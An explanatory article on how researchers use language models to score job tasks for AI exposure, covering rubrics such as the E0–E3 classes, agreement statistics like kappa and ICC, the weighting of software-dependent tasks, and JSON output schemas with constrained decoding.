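# Scoring job tasks for AI exposure with language models, and checking the scores against human judgement

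## Exposure scores and the statistics used to check them

An exposure score estimates how far artificial intelligence could do, or speed up, one task in a job. A rater reads a short description of the task, applies a rubric (a written definition and scale) and returns a number or a class. The rater may be an expert, a paid crowdworker or, increasingly since 2023, a large language model. Researchers average the task scores for occupations, industries and workforces, and organizations such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund use such averages to describe which workers AI may affect. How far researchers can rely on a language model's scores depends on whether other raters would give similar scores and whether the scores measure what researchers think they measure.

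### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The habit of scoring tasks instead of whole jobs comes from labour economics. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work, as a series of tasks such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which of them a computer could perform. Cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. The three economists called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and they wrote output as

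Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here L_R is routine labour, L_N nonroutine labour and C computer capital. Because C and L_R are added inside the bracket, computers can replace routine labour unit for unit. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so it becomes more productive as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. The same technology can therefore displace a worker from some tasks and make that worker more valuable in others. In US data, the model explained 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same.

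Autor (2013) later defined the terms in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*. Tasks are the pieces of work that produce output, skills are the abilities that workers bring to them, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a firm making a smartphone. The firm needs design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and many other tasks, and it can assign each to different kinds of workers or machines.

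Estimates of automation risk depend a good deal on whether they treat an occupation as a whole or account for its separate tasks. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability of computerisation for whole occupations and put about 47% of US employment at risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that high-risk estimates fell to 9–14% across OECD countries when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for the mix of tasks inside each occupation. The two figures cover different countries, so the change of unit may not explain the whole gap. A lower estimate does make sense, because an occupation with many automatable tasks usually has others that can't be automated.

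One weakness of task lists is that they treat work as separable. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), whose *GPTs are GPTs* is the source of the most widely used exposure scores, conceded that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown misrepresents how people work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a list of tasks leaves out tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one step affects the next. One highly exposed task need not end a job, and its effect depends on how closely the job's tasks are linked. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes weak bundles, from which AI can take one task and leave a narrower human job, from bundles whose tasks complement each other strongly enough to stay together.

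### O*NET and ISCO-08

Most of the task lists come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0 came out in August 2026, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes the main inputs as data from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts. The database holds 18,838 task statements, roughly twenty per occupation, and O*NET's *Task Statements* links each one to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0; the others are "supplemental". O*NET also has about two thousand broader Detailed Work Activities, which several occupations can share. There are fewer of these to score, but they lose detail that matters. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that gambling cage workers and online merchants share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", though cage workers cash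 cheques in person and merchants send confirmations by e-mail.

Outside the United States, researchers often use ISCO-08, the classification that the International Labour Organization (ILO) maintains. The ILO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008 (ISCO-08)* divides all jobs into 436 unit groups, which combine into 130 minor, 43 sub-major and 10 major groups. The group definitions include lists of typical tasks.

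Both sources give every job in an occupation the same list. Autor objected that this hides differences between individual workers and fixes the list at one moment, while the databases are expensive to update. Fixing the list matters because studies of German survey data found that changes in the country's task structure between 1979 and 1999 came mainly from changes within detailed occupations, which a fixed list cannot capture. Lund and colleagues also note a gap in coverage, since O*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose labour helps train AI systems.

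Job adverts offer finer detail than O*NET but produce far more tasks to rate. For the survey in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert*, 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields each received the five most important tasks from each of five occupations. At 25 tasks per person, rating every O*NET task once would take about 750 experts. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2,729,344 tasks from UK Civil Service vacancies, which would take about 109,000 experts. A single rater who spent thirty seconds on each task could finish O*NET in about four working weeks but would need roughly thirteen years for the Civil Service tasks. Having several people rate each task multiplies the hours, and all the tasks have to be rated again whenever the rubric changes or AI systems improve enough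 to make the old ratings out of date.

### Exposure, adoption and job loss

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Other researchers define exposure as the share of a task that AI could perform. Both definitions describe what is technically possible, so exposure "is neither adoption nor an employment outcome", as Ledingham and colleagues put it. Neither definition distinguishes between helping workers and replacing them.

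Several decisions come between an exposure score and a job loss, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. Adoption means that an organisation puts a system to use, and cost can prevent it even where the technology works. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots extensively in its Japanese plants but far less in India, where labour was cheap. Automation in practice goes further than adoption, because the machine takes over a task that a person used to do. Airport kiosks, for instance, took over issuing boarding passes from gate agents, while computers made the agents better at finding alternative flights for stranded passengers.

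Changes in a group's pay and employment depend on more than the tasks it loses. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. Having 10% more new tasks was associated with an 8.5% rise in relative wages and a 26% rise in hours. Exposure scores leave out these new tasks because they rate only tasks that already exist.

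The best-known figures in the field come from Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures describe how the work in each occupation relates to the technology of early 2023 and the software that developers might build on it, not how many employers would adopt it or when.

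### From expert labels to language models

Researchers measured exposure for years before language models could do it. Frey and Osborne had experts label 70 occupations and trained an algorithm on the labels. The Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* explains that the algorithm then predicted how automatable another 632 occupations were, for a total of 702 that covered 97% of the US workforce.

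Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, measured how suitable 18,156 O*NET tasks were for machine learning. They found that most occupations had some suitable tasks but few occupations were fully automatable. The raters were crowdworkers, about seven for each work activity, according to Empirical Economics of AI's dataset catalogue entry, *Brynjolfsson et al. (2018)*. A third approach used no raters. Webb compared the text of AI patents with task descriptions, and a task scored highly if it resembled what inventors were patenting.

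In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues gave their rubric to human annotators and, with small changes of wording, to an early version of GPT-4. The rubric sorted tasks into no exposure (E0), direct exposure (E1) and exposure that depends on extra software (E2) or image capabilities (E3). The annotators labelled work activities and a subset of the tasks, while the model labelled every pair of task and occupation. The practice spread quickly once others saw that a model could cover the whole database. For example, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ran seven open-weight models over all 18,796 O*NET pairs then available. Economists still use the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026.

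### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, whether they come from two raters using the same rubric or from one rater on two occasions. Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Poor reliability limits validity, because scores that are mostly noise cannot correlate strongly with anything else. Reliable scores can still be invalid, because raters can make the same mistake.

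A survey question that Autor helped to write shows how this can happen. He and a colleague wanted to find out how much routine work people did, meaning work that a machine could be programmed to do, so they asked how much of the day went on "short, repetitive tasks". Security guards, cleaners and food service workers reported about as much as clerical workers did, and transport workers reported substantially more. Their answers were sensible, since driving a delivery van is repetitive for the driver, but it was very hard to automate at the time. Even if every driver had given the same answer, the question would have measured how tedious the work was rather than whether a machine could do it.

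Similarly, exposure scores run the risk that a language model and a human panel agree because both rely on the same general impression of an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but did not represent a wide range of occupations, and they treated neither the human nor the GPT-4 labels as ground truth. Agreement with such a panel is useful evidence, but it is stronger evidence when the panel knows the work. Mouchel and colleagues argue that researchers have to show that an exposure score is valid rather than assume it. One way is to compare the scores with something other than opinion, such as records of AI use, although a task may be missing from one company's records because people do it with another company's product.

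### Agreement between numerical scores

When scores are numbers, two raters can agree on the order of the tasks (rank agreement) or on the scores themselves (level agreement). Pearson's correlation measures how closely a plot of one rater's scores against the other's follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when all the points lie on an upward-sloping line, whatever its height or steepness. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks. It equals 1 whenever both raters put the tasks in the same order, even if the relation between their scores is curved.

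The simplest statistics for level agreement are bias and mean absolute error. Bias is the average of the model's score minus the human score, so it shows whether the model scores tasks too high or too low overall. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign. A model that scores half the tasks 0.2 too high and half 0.2 too low has zero bias but a mean absolute error of 0.2.

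Suppose a human panel gives five tasks average scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and a model scores every one of them 0.2 lower:

| Task | Human mean | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Both correlations are exactly 1. The bias is −0.2 and the mean absolute error is 0.2. A study that only ranks tasks by exposure would get the same ranking from the model's scores as from the panel's. A count of exposed tasks would differ, however. If "exposed" means a score of at least 0.5, three of the five tasks are exposed under the panel's scores and two under the model's.

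The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks rather than from noise or differences between raters. It has several versions, and authors do not always say which they used. In the example, the "consistency" version is 1 because it ignores a constant gap between raters, while the "absolute agreement" version is 0.76 because it counts that gap as disagreement. The result also depends on how varied the tasks are. If the panel's five scores had been evenly spaced between 0.5 and 0.7, the same gap of 0.2 would have lowered the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.24.

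Another choice is whether to report the ICC of a single rater or of the raters' average. Eight raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.40 have an ICC of 0.84 for their mean, because independent errors partly cancel. This is the statistical reason to use an ensemble score, the average of several models' scores for the same task. Averaging helps less if the models make the same errors, and it does not remove a bias they all share.

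### Agreement between classes

For classes such as "exposed" and "not exposed", the obvious statistic is percentage agreement, the share of tasks that two raters put in the same class. Its drawback is that raters can agree often by luck, above all when one class is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two raters each call 20 of 100 tasks exposed and that 10 tasks are on both lists:

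| | Rater 2: exposed | Rater 2: not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: exposed | 10 | 10 |
| Rater 1: not exposed | 10 | 70 |

Suppose two raters each label 20 of 100 tasks "exposed", and 10 of those tasks are the same. They also agree that 70 tasks are "not exposed", so they agree on 80% of tasks. If each had assigned 20 "exposed" labels at random, they would both be expected to choose "exposed" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks and "not exposed" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A third rater who labelled nothing "exposed" would also agree with the first on 80% of tasks, but with a kappa of zero. Kappa depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare across studies. If each of the two raters had labelled 50 tasks "exposed", the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

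Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha accounts for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than the basic form of kappa, which takes two raters and treats every disagreement alike. It can handle any number of raters and tasks that some raters skipped, and on an ordered scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

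Eloundou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with their human annotators shows the problem of the rare class. The two agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task had direct exposure, but Pearson's correlation was only 0.223. The annotators put about 15% of tasks in that class and GPT-4 about 14%, so chance alone would produce roughly 75% agreement, which implies a kappa of about 0.23. When the researchers also gave half credit to tasks that would need extra software, agreement fell to 65.6% but the correlation rose to 0.591.

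## Rubrics: what the model is asked to judge

An exposure score depends on the credit given to tasks that need extra software. It also depends on how the rubric defines what counts as AI, what the AI has to achieve and what form the answer takes. Researchers' rubrics differ so much that two exposure scores for the same task may not measure the same thing.

### Time saved: the E0–E3 classes

Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, any tools that the task mentions and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could read and write text, but it could take in only 2,000 words of context and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then chose one of four classes:

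- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot cut the time for the task by at least half at equivalent quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, can cut the time by at least half.
- **E2, exposure through software.** The model alone may not save that much time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would.
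- **E3, exposure given image capabilities.** The worker would save significant time with the model and a system that can view, caption and create still images.

Quality counts as equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. E1 covers tasks such as translating a text or summarising a medium-length document. E2 covers searching an organisation's own files or retrieving current facts from the internet. The researchers separated E3 from E2 only to make labelling easier and merged the two in their analysis.

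The rubric came with worked examples. Repairing products after an inspection is E0 because more than half of the task is manual work. Prescribing allergy medication is E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a doctor would still have to decide. Booking a restaurant table is also E2, which is harder to justify. According to the explanation, although booking sites already automate the task and a language model may add nothing, someone could build software to pass requests to such a site.

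That example shows how much E2 ratings depend on the rater's imagination. The literal definition of E0 also fits every E2 task, because the model alone falls short in both cases. A rater therefore has to rule out E2 before choosing E0, and a rater who tries harder to think of suitable software will label more tasks as exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily and because they expected adoption to be fastest where the gains were large. They also set it high because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the raters' estimates. In their own trial labelling, a 50% saving corresponded closely to a model doing the core of a task or nearly all of it.

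Mouchel and colleagues kept the threshold but rewrote the classes for 2026. They imagine an agent that can browse the web and work in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace with the worker's own logins. Looking up current facts, which was E2 in 2023, now counts towards E1, and E2 requires something more, such as a custom connection to a company database. The prompt also tells the model to judge the task by its main bottleneck. For example, drafting a speech may be E1, but delivering it is E0. A rise in E1 between the two rubrics could reflect the imagined worker's additional software as well as models getting better at the same tasks.

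### Probabilities and a lower threshold

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built their scores on British surveys in which workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities. Some of these, such as problem solving, are so broad that AI could help with one part and not another. The researchers therefore asked each model to divide probability among the four classes instead of choosing one. The models rated every activity separately for 25 groups of occupations. They were also told to consider the tools workers already use and to count only what generative AI would add, which would rule out some cases like the restaurant booking.

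The threshold in this rubric is a time saving of 25%. Raising it to 50%, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4%. But the ranking of tasks hardly changed, with a rank agreement of 0.90.

Henseke and colleagues also had a model score tasks with the original 2023 rubric. Agreement with the scores the same model had given under their own rubric was only 0.57. The average score under the 2023 rubric was 0.54, while none of their nine models had averaged more than 0.46 under their own. This is surprising because the 2023 rubric has a stricter threshold, which should lower the scores. Other differences, such as having to pick one class, evidently raised the scores by more than the threshold lowered them.

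### Shares and five-point scales

Ledingham and colleagues defined exposure by how much of a task's substantive content today's AI could do, with no reference to time. Their initial prompt used a continuous scale from 0.0 to 1.0, with a description and a worked example for each band, and required the model to give its reasoning before the score. By their account, the ILO also scores from 0 to 1 but takes its reference points from worker surveys and expert panels, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a scale from 0 to 10.

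A score of 0.5 means different things under these rubrics. Where E2 earns half credit, a task scores 0.5 if future software could at least halve the time it takes, even if that software could do the whole task. On Ledingham and colleagues' scale, 0.5 means today's AI could do half the content.

In *Towards the Terminator Economy*, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) had three small open models rate how well AI could perform each of 19,281 O*NET tasks, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The researchers counted image-processing systems and robots as AI alongside language models, so a physical task could score highly. They kept the score that at least two models gave or, if all three differed, the lowest. For teaching procedures to staff, scores of 2, 3 and 2 became a 2. The rule is meant to be conservative, but a change in one model's score can make the result jump. Scores of 2, 4 and 5 become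 a 2, but if the first model had answered 4, the result would have been 4.

AI may perform a task well and still leave a person involved, so Colombo and colleagues added a replacement score. A larger model read a summary of the three models' reasons for their exposure scores and rated AI's involvement from 1 (none) to 5 (complete replacement of the person). It also recorded whether the task would still need human supervision. Most teaching occupations scored high on exposure and low on replacement. The two scores are not independent, because the replacement score draws on the reasons given for the exposure score.

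As a check, 12 people recruited online reviewed 400 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each task. They agreed with the exposure score 75% of the time and with the replacement score 71% of the time, and they rejected both in 2% of cases. These figures probably overstate how well the scores match human judgement, because the reviewers saw each score and a written justification before giving their opinion, and it is easier to accept a plausible number than to arrive at the same one unprompted.

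A scale from poor to excellent also has no natural point at which a job becomes "exposed". Colombo and colleagues divided the occupation scores into thirds and concluded that the top third, which accounted for 34% of US employment, was highly exposed. A figure near one third is unsurprising when the scores are divided this way. They also found that jobs and wages grew faster in the more exposed occupations between 2003 and 2023. Language models of the kind they asked about did not exist for most of that period, so this finding is weak evidence about the models' effects.

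### Whether AI could learn the task

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt a task and rewarding good results. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked how feasible it would be to train AI this way on each O*NET task, using methods available now or plausible within five years. Their rubric first checks whether a task can be done mainly by digital means. If it cannot, it scores zero, as 43.9% of tasks did.

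For the remaining tasks, the model gives a score from 1 to 10 on eight questions:

1. How objectively can someone verify success?
2. How cheaply can developers simulate the setting?
3. How much of the relevant information is available in digital form?
4. How similar is one instance of the task to the next?
5. How few decisions have to follow one another?
6. How quick and specific is the feedback?
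7. How easily can software operate the tools?
8. Does the work leave a product that someone can grade?

The index puts the average on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (average of the eight scores − 1) ÷ 9 × 100.

The index is an average, so a high score on one question can make up for a low score on another. This fits poorly with the second question, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that training requires a setting developers can simulate. A task that scored 1 on that question and 8 on all the others would still have an index of 68. Data entry keyers, the highest-ranked occupation in their results, average 76.

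Much of the agreement between the reinforcement-learning index and GPT-4's 2023 scores comes from the low scores that both rubrics give to physical work. Across occupations, the two have a correlation of 0.912 when E2 gets half credit. When only the tasks that pass the physical test are kept, the correlation falls to 0.379, and the index's correlation with the 2023 human labels is −0.102. Power plant operators score high on the index but low on the 2023 scores, because their work involves little text but has outcomes that are easy to check. Musicians and chief executives show the opposite pattern.

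### One task under three rubrics

Suppose a clerk spends an hour turning the transcript of a team meeting into minutes. If a language model writes the first draft, the clerk needs only 36 minutes, mostly to check who agreed to do what. The time saving is 40%. Raters might then reach these hypothetical results:

| What the rater judges | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can halve the time | A saving of 40% is too small, but software that linked each line of the minutes to the recording might speed up the checking | E2, or E0 if the rater doubts that such software would help enough |
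| What share of the content AI could perform | AI writes almost all of the text, and the clerk confirms the decisions | 0.8 |
| Whether AI could learn the task | Transcripts are easy to supply and minutes are easy to inspect, but good minutes vary with the meeting; the eight scores average 7.4 | 71 out of 100 |

None of these raters has made a mistake. AI can produce most of a document without saving most of the time, because someone has to check it. Under Henseke and colleagues' threshold of 25%, the same saving would point to E1. The 2023 rubric also has a 2,000-word limit, and the transcript of an hour's meeting would usually be far longer. A rater who followed that rubric strictly could not choose E1, however much time the draft saved.

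### From classes to a number

To average the classes over an occupation, researchers first turn each one into a number:

- E0 counts as 0.
- E1 counts as 1.
- E2 and E3 count as a chosen weight, δ, between 0 and 1.

Eloundou and colleagues reported results for weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, which they called alpha, beta and zeta. Under the human labels, the average task score was 0.15 for alpha, 0.31 for beta and 0.47 for zeta. Henseke and colleagues applied the same formula to probabilities, adding the probability of E1 to half the combined probability of E2 and E3.

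Take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Its score is

(2 × 1 + 5 × δ + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.2 + 0.5δ.

Now compare it with a second occupation that has four E1 tasks, one E2 task and five E0 tasks:

| Weight on E2 | First occupation | Second occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The second occupation is twice as exposed as the first at a weight of 0, equally exposed at 0.5 and less exposed at 1, so the weight can change the order of occupations as well as their scores. It can also determine whether an occupation counts as exposed. If the cut-off is a score above 0.5, the first occupation qualifies only when the weight is more than 0.6.

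Mouchel and colleagues repeated this calculation for the US workforce. They compared GPT-4's 2023 labels, the benchmark, with two versions of their own index. One version averages seven models equally, while the other is calibrated, meaning that it weights the models to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The table gives the number of workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5:

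| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 benchmark | Equal average | Calibrated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index gives a higher share of exposed workers than the benchmark at weights of 0.25 or less, and a lower share at 0.5 or more. The equal average also goes from higher to lower than the benchmark, but between 0.5 and 0.75. The benchmark is by far the most sensitive to the weight, rising from about 4% of workers to 57% as the weight increases, because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with between 12% and 24% for the seven newer models. Part of the benchmark's jump above 0.5 may also come from the cut-off. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly 0.5 at the usual weight, which is not enough to count as exposed, but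 any higher weight puts it over the cut-off.

The comparison cannot show that the newer models give more sceptical scores than GPT-4 on the same question, because the newer models used the 2026 rubric. That rubric moves some software-dependent tasks into E1 and requires the model to judge the main bottleneck. Mouchel and colleagues accept that differences from the benchmark combine the effects of the rubric, the models and the prompt.

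### Is the weight a value judgement?

Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice, meaning that it depends on the purpose of the index and that no data can settle it. Two people might agree that software could halve the time a task takes and that nobody has built it yet, but disagree about whether to call the worker exposed. A government has reason to give unbuilt software little weight when deciding whom to retrain this year, and more when planning school courses for the next decade.

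Other researchers describe the weight in ways that evidence could test. Eloundou and colleagues use half credit to reflect the extra investment that the software would require. Henseke and colleagues treat half credit as a scenario in which roughly half of the feasible software connections spread in the near term.

Henseke and colleagues estimated a weight from British workers' reports of whether they used AI. They compared how strongly reported use rose with E2 and E3 exposure with how strongly it rose with E1 exposure. For their reference model the ratio was 0.335, with a standard error of 0.127, so the plausible range runs from about 0.09 to 0.58. One of the nine models gave a ratio of 2.04, and the others ranged from −0.08 to 0.73. Using the estimated weights instead of 0.5 made almost no difference to how well the scores separated AI users from non-users. The ratio is not exactly the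 formula's δ, because the researchers converted both kinds of exposure to percentile ranks before comparing them.

Mouchel and colleagues' own results also qualify their claim. Of the five weights, 0.5 gives the benchmark its highest correlation with Claude use across occupations, while 0.25 is best for the calibrated index and 0 for the equal average. Whether an index should predict current use or describe potential would still depend on its purpose, but if the only purpose were to predict current use, researchers could choose the weight that predicts best. That choice would go out of date as developers built the missing software, and it would provide little information about tasks for which nobody has built it yet.

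Even for prediction, the data do little to narrow the count of exposed workers. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 lowers the correlation between the equal average and Claude use only from 0.675 to 0.630, but raises the number of exposed workers from 13.9 million to 48.7 million. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone publishing an index for policy use report the headline figures under several weights.

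## Output schemas and sensitivity to the prompt

Besides giving a model a rubric for judging tasks, researchers usually specify an output schema so that a program can average the judgements. The schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each field may hold. It affects which tasks get a score and sometimes what the score is.

### What goes wrong with free text

A language model asked to score a task from 0 to 1 may write "0.7", "about 70%", "7/10" or "between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the software". A person can interpret all of these, but a program needs a rule for each, and simple rules can fail without warning. For example, if a model answers "Although 60% of the work is physical, I would score this task 0.3", a program that looks for the first number will record 60, or 0.6 if it converts percentages. The second error is worse because 0.6 looks like a real score, which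 makes it harder to notice.

These problems grow with the number of tasks. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, an earlier version of the Civil Service study, sent 216,548 job adverts to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an estimated $1,144, or about half a cent each. Checking that many answers by hand would cost far more. Removing processing errors and adverts with fewer than two tasks left 212,048, about 2% fewer. Some failures came from the adverts rather than the output format, because some departments had typed the duties into the wrong field. The researchers ran those adverts again using the other field.

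In the 2026 version, which has 2.7 million tasks, a 1% failure rate would leave about 27,000 without a usable score. These tasks would probably differ from the rest, because a model's output is more likely to be a hedge or a request for more information when a task is hard to judge. Leaving them out could therefore bias an average, whereas losing tasks at random would hardly change it.

### Asking, checking and constraining

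The simplest remedy is to ask for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, such as "score": 0.7. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, did this for 9.4 million US job adverts. They set out the layout of the answer in their prompts and told the model to return only valid JSON, with no explanation or extra text. Models usually comply, but they can still leave out a bracket, skip a task or invent a label, so a program has to check the answers.

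Tool calling makes a model more likely to follow the schema. Developers introduced it so that models could operate other software. The developer describes a function and its inputs, and the model responds with a value for each input. Scoring tasks doesn't require a real function, because the description serves as a form for the model to fill in. Ledingham and colleagues used tool calling in 2025 and wrote a Python package, LLMBo, that checks every response against the schema. The check keeps malformed answers out of the data but doesn't replace them.

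The check is also only as strict as the schema. In the 2025 study, the schema defined the score as a decimal number and gave the range from 0 to 1 only in a description for the model to read, so a score of 7.0 would have met the formal definition.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then rules out the tokens that would break the schema, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks from the tokens that are left. Suppose a model would have answered "high" with probability 0.5, "0.7" with probability 0.3 and "0.8" with probability 0.2. If the schema allows only numbers, the probabilities become 0.6 for "0.7" and 0.4 for "0.8".

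A schema that allows only one decimal place cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding the score. Suppose a model would have written 0.68. The software blocks any further digit after 0.6, so the score is 0.6, whereas rounding would have given 0.7. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that blocking tokens step by step can distort a model's probabilities, so that the answers are all valid but do not appear in the proportions that the model's own probabilities imply. Listing the allowed values in the prompt as well should reduce the problem, because the model will then seldom begin a number that it cannot finish.

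| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for JSON in the prompt | Nothing | Extra text, broken JSON, missing tasks, invented labels |
| Tool calling with validation | Every accepted answer fits the schema | Rejected answers leave gaps unless the model tries again |
| Constrained decoding | Every completed answer fits the schema | The answer may hit a length limit, or the constraint may change it |

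The word "completed" matters in the last row because an answer that reaches its length limit can stop halfway through a field. Mouchel and colleagues used constrained decoding and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, but they still had to limit their index's calibration sample to tasks for which all seven models returned a valid label.

A standard JSON schema can require four probabilities to be between 0 and 1, but it can't require them to add up to 1. Henseke and colleagues, whose models divided probability among the four exposure classes, put that rule in the prompt and checked the results afterwards. Across 18,698 ratings, they found only tiny rounding errors. Two further ratings were missing because of connection errors with the model's provider.

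None of these methods ensures that a score is correct. Randomly chosen scores could pass every check, and so could a wrong score, such as 0.9 for searching a prison cell.

### A schema for one scored task

The following schema, written for illustration, describes the answer for a single task:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "task_number": {"type": "integer"},
    "reasoning": {
      "type": "string",
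      "description": "One sentence explaining the score"
    },
    "score": {
      "enum": [0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5,
               0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0]
    }
  },
  "required": ["task_number", "reasoning", "score"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid answer for a clerk who writes up meetings might be:

```
{
  "task_number": 4,
  "reasoning": "AI could draft the minutes, but the clerk must confirm what was agreed.",
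  "score": 0.8
}
```

**Reasoning before the score.** Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify a score the model has already written. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so a model that is only asked for JSON may swap them, but constrained decoding software commonly follows the order in the schema.

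The justification also gives researchers something to inspect. Henseke and colleagues found that justifications mentioning things AI could help with were associated with higher scores, and those mentioning human constraints with lower ones. This held even among ratings of the same task in the same occupation. The justifications therefore fit the scores, but they may not have caused them, because a model could write a fitting justification for a score it would have given anyway.

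**Unique task numbers.** Researchers often save money by sending several tasks in one request, and the answers then have to find their way back to the right tasks. Ledingham and colleagues give an example of a job in visa processing with six tasks:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Process visit visa applications | 0.8 |
| 2. Print documents for migration casework | 0.9 |
| 3. Manage complex visa applications | 0.6 |
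| 4. Introduce new services for customers | 0.4 |
| 5. Manage change in the decision-making centre | 0.3 |
| 6. Promote the organisation's staffing plans | 0.2 |

Suppose a model scored this list but skipped the second task, printing. A program that matched scores to tasks by position would give printing the 0.6 that belongs to complex applications. Each later task would get the score of the one below it, except the last, which would have no score. The number of tasks at or above 0.7, the study's cut-off for high exposure, would fall from two to one, and the average recorded score would fall from 0.53 to 0.46. If each score came with its task number, the program could detect that number 2 was missing and request it again.

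The schema requires each task number to be a whole number but doesn't specify which tasks the model received, so the program has to compare the task numbers that come back with those it sent.

A closed list of eleven values puts every answer on the same scale and rules out answers such as 7, 70 and "high". The loss of precision is probably small. When Ledingham and colleagues allowed any decimal in 2025, Claude typically gave rounded scores anyway, and the researchers adjusted the boundaries of their exposure bands to allow for that. But if the list contains only scores, the model can't mark a task as unintelligible, and must give an exposure score even to a line about pension benefits that ended up in the task list by mistake. The 2026 version of the study has a separate prompt that sorts tasks into categories of work, with a zero for tasks that fit none of them. A scoring schema could include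 a similar option, as long as nobody mistook it for a score of 0.0.

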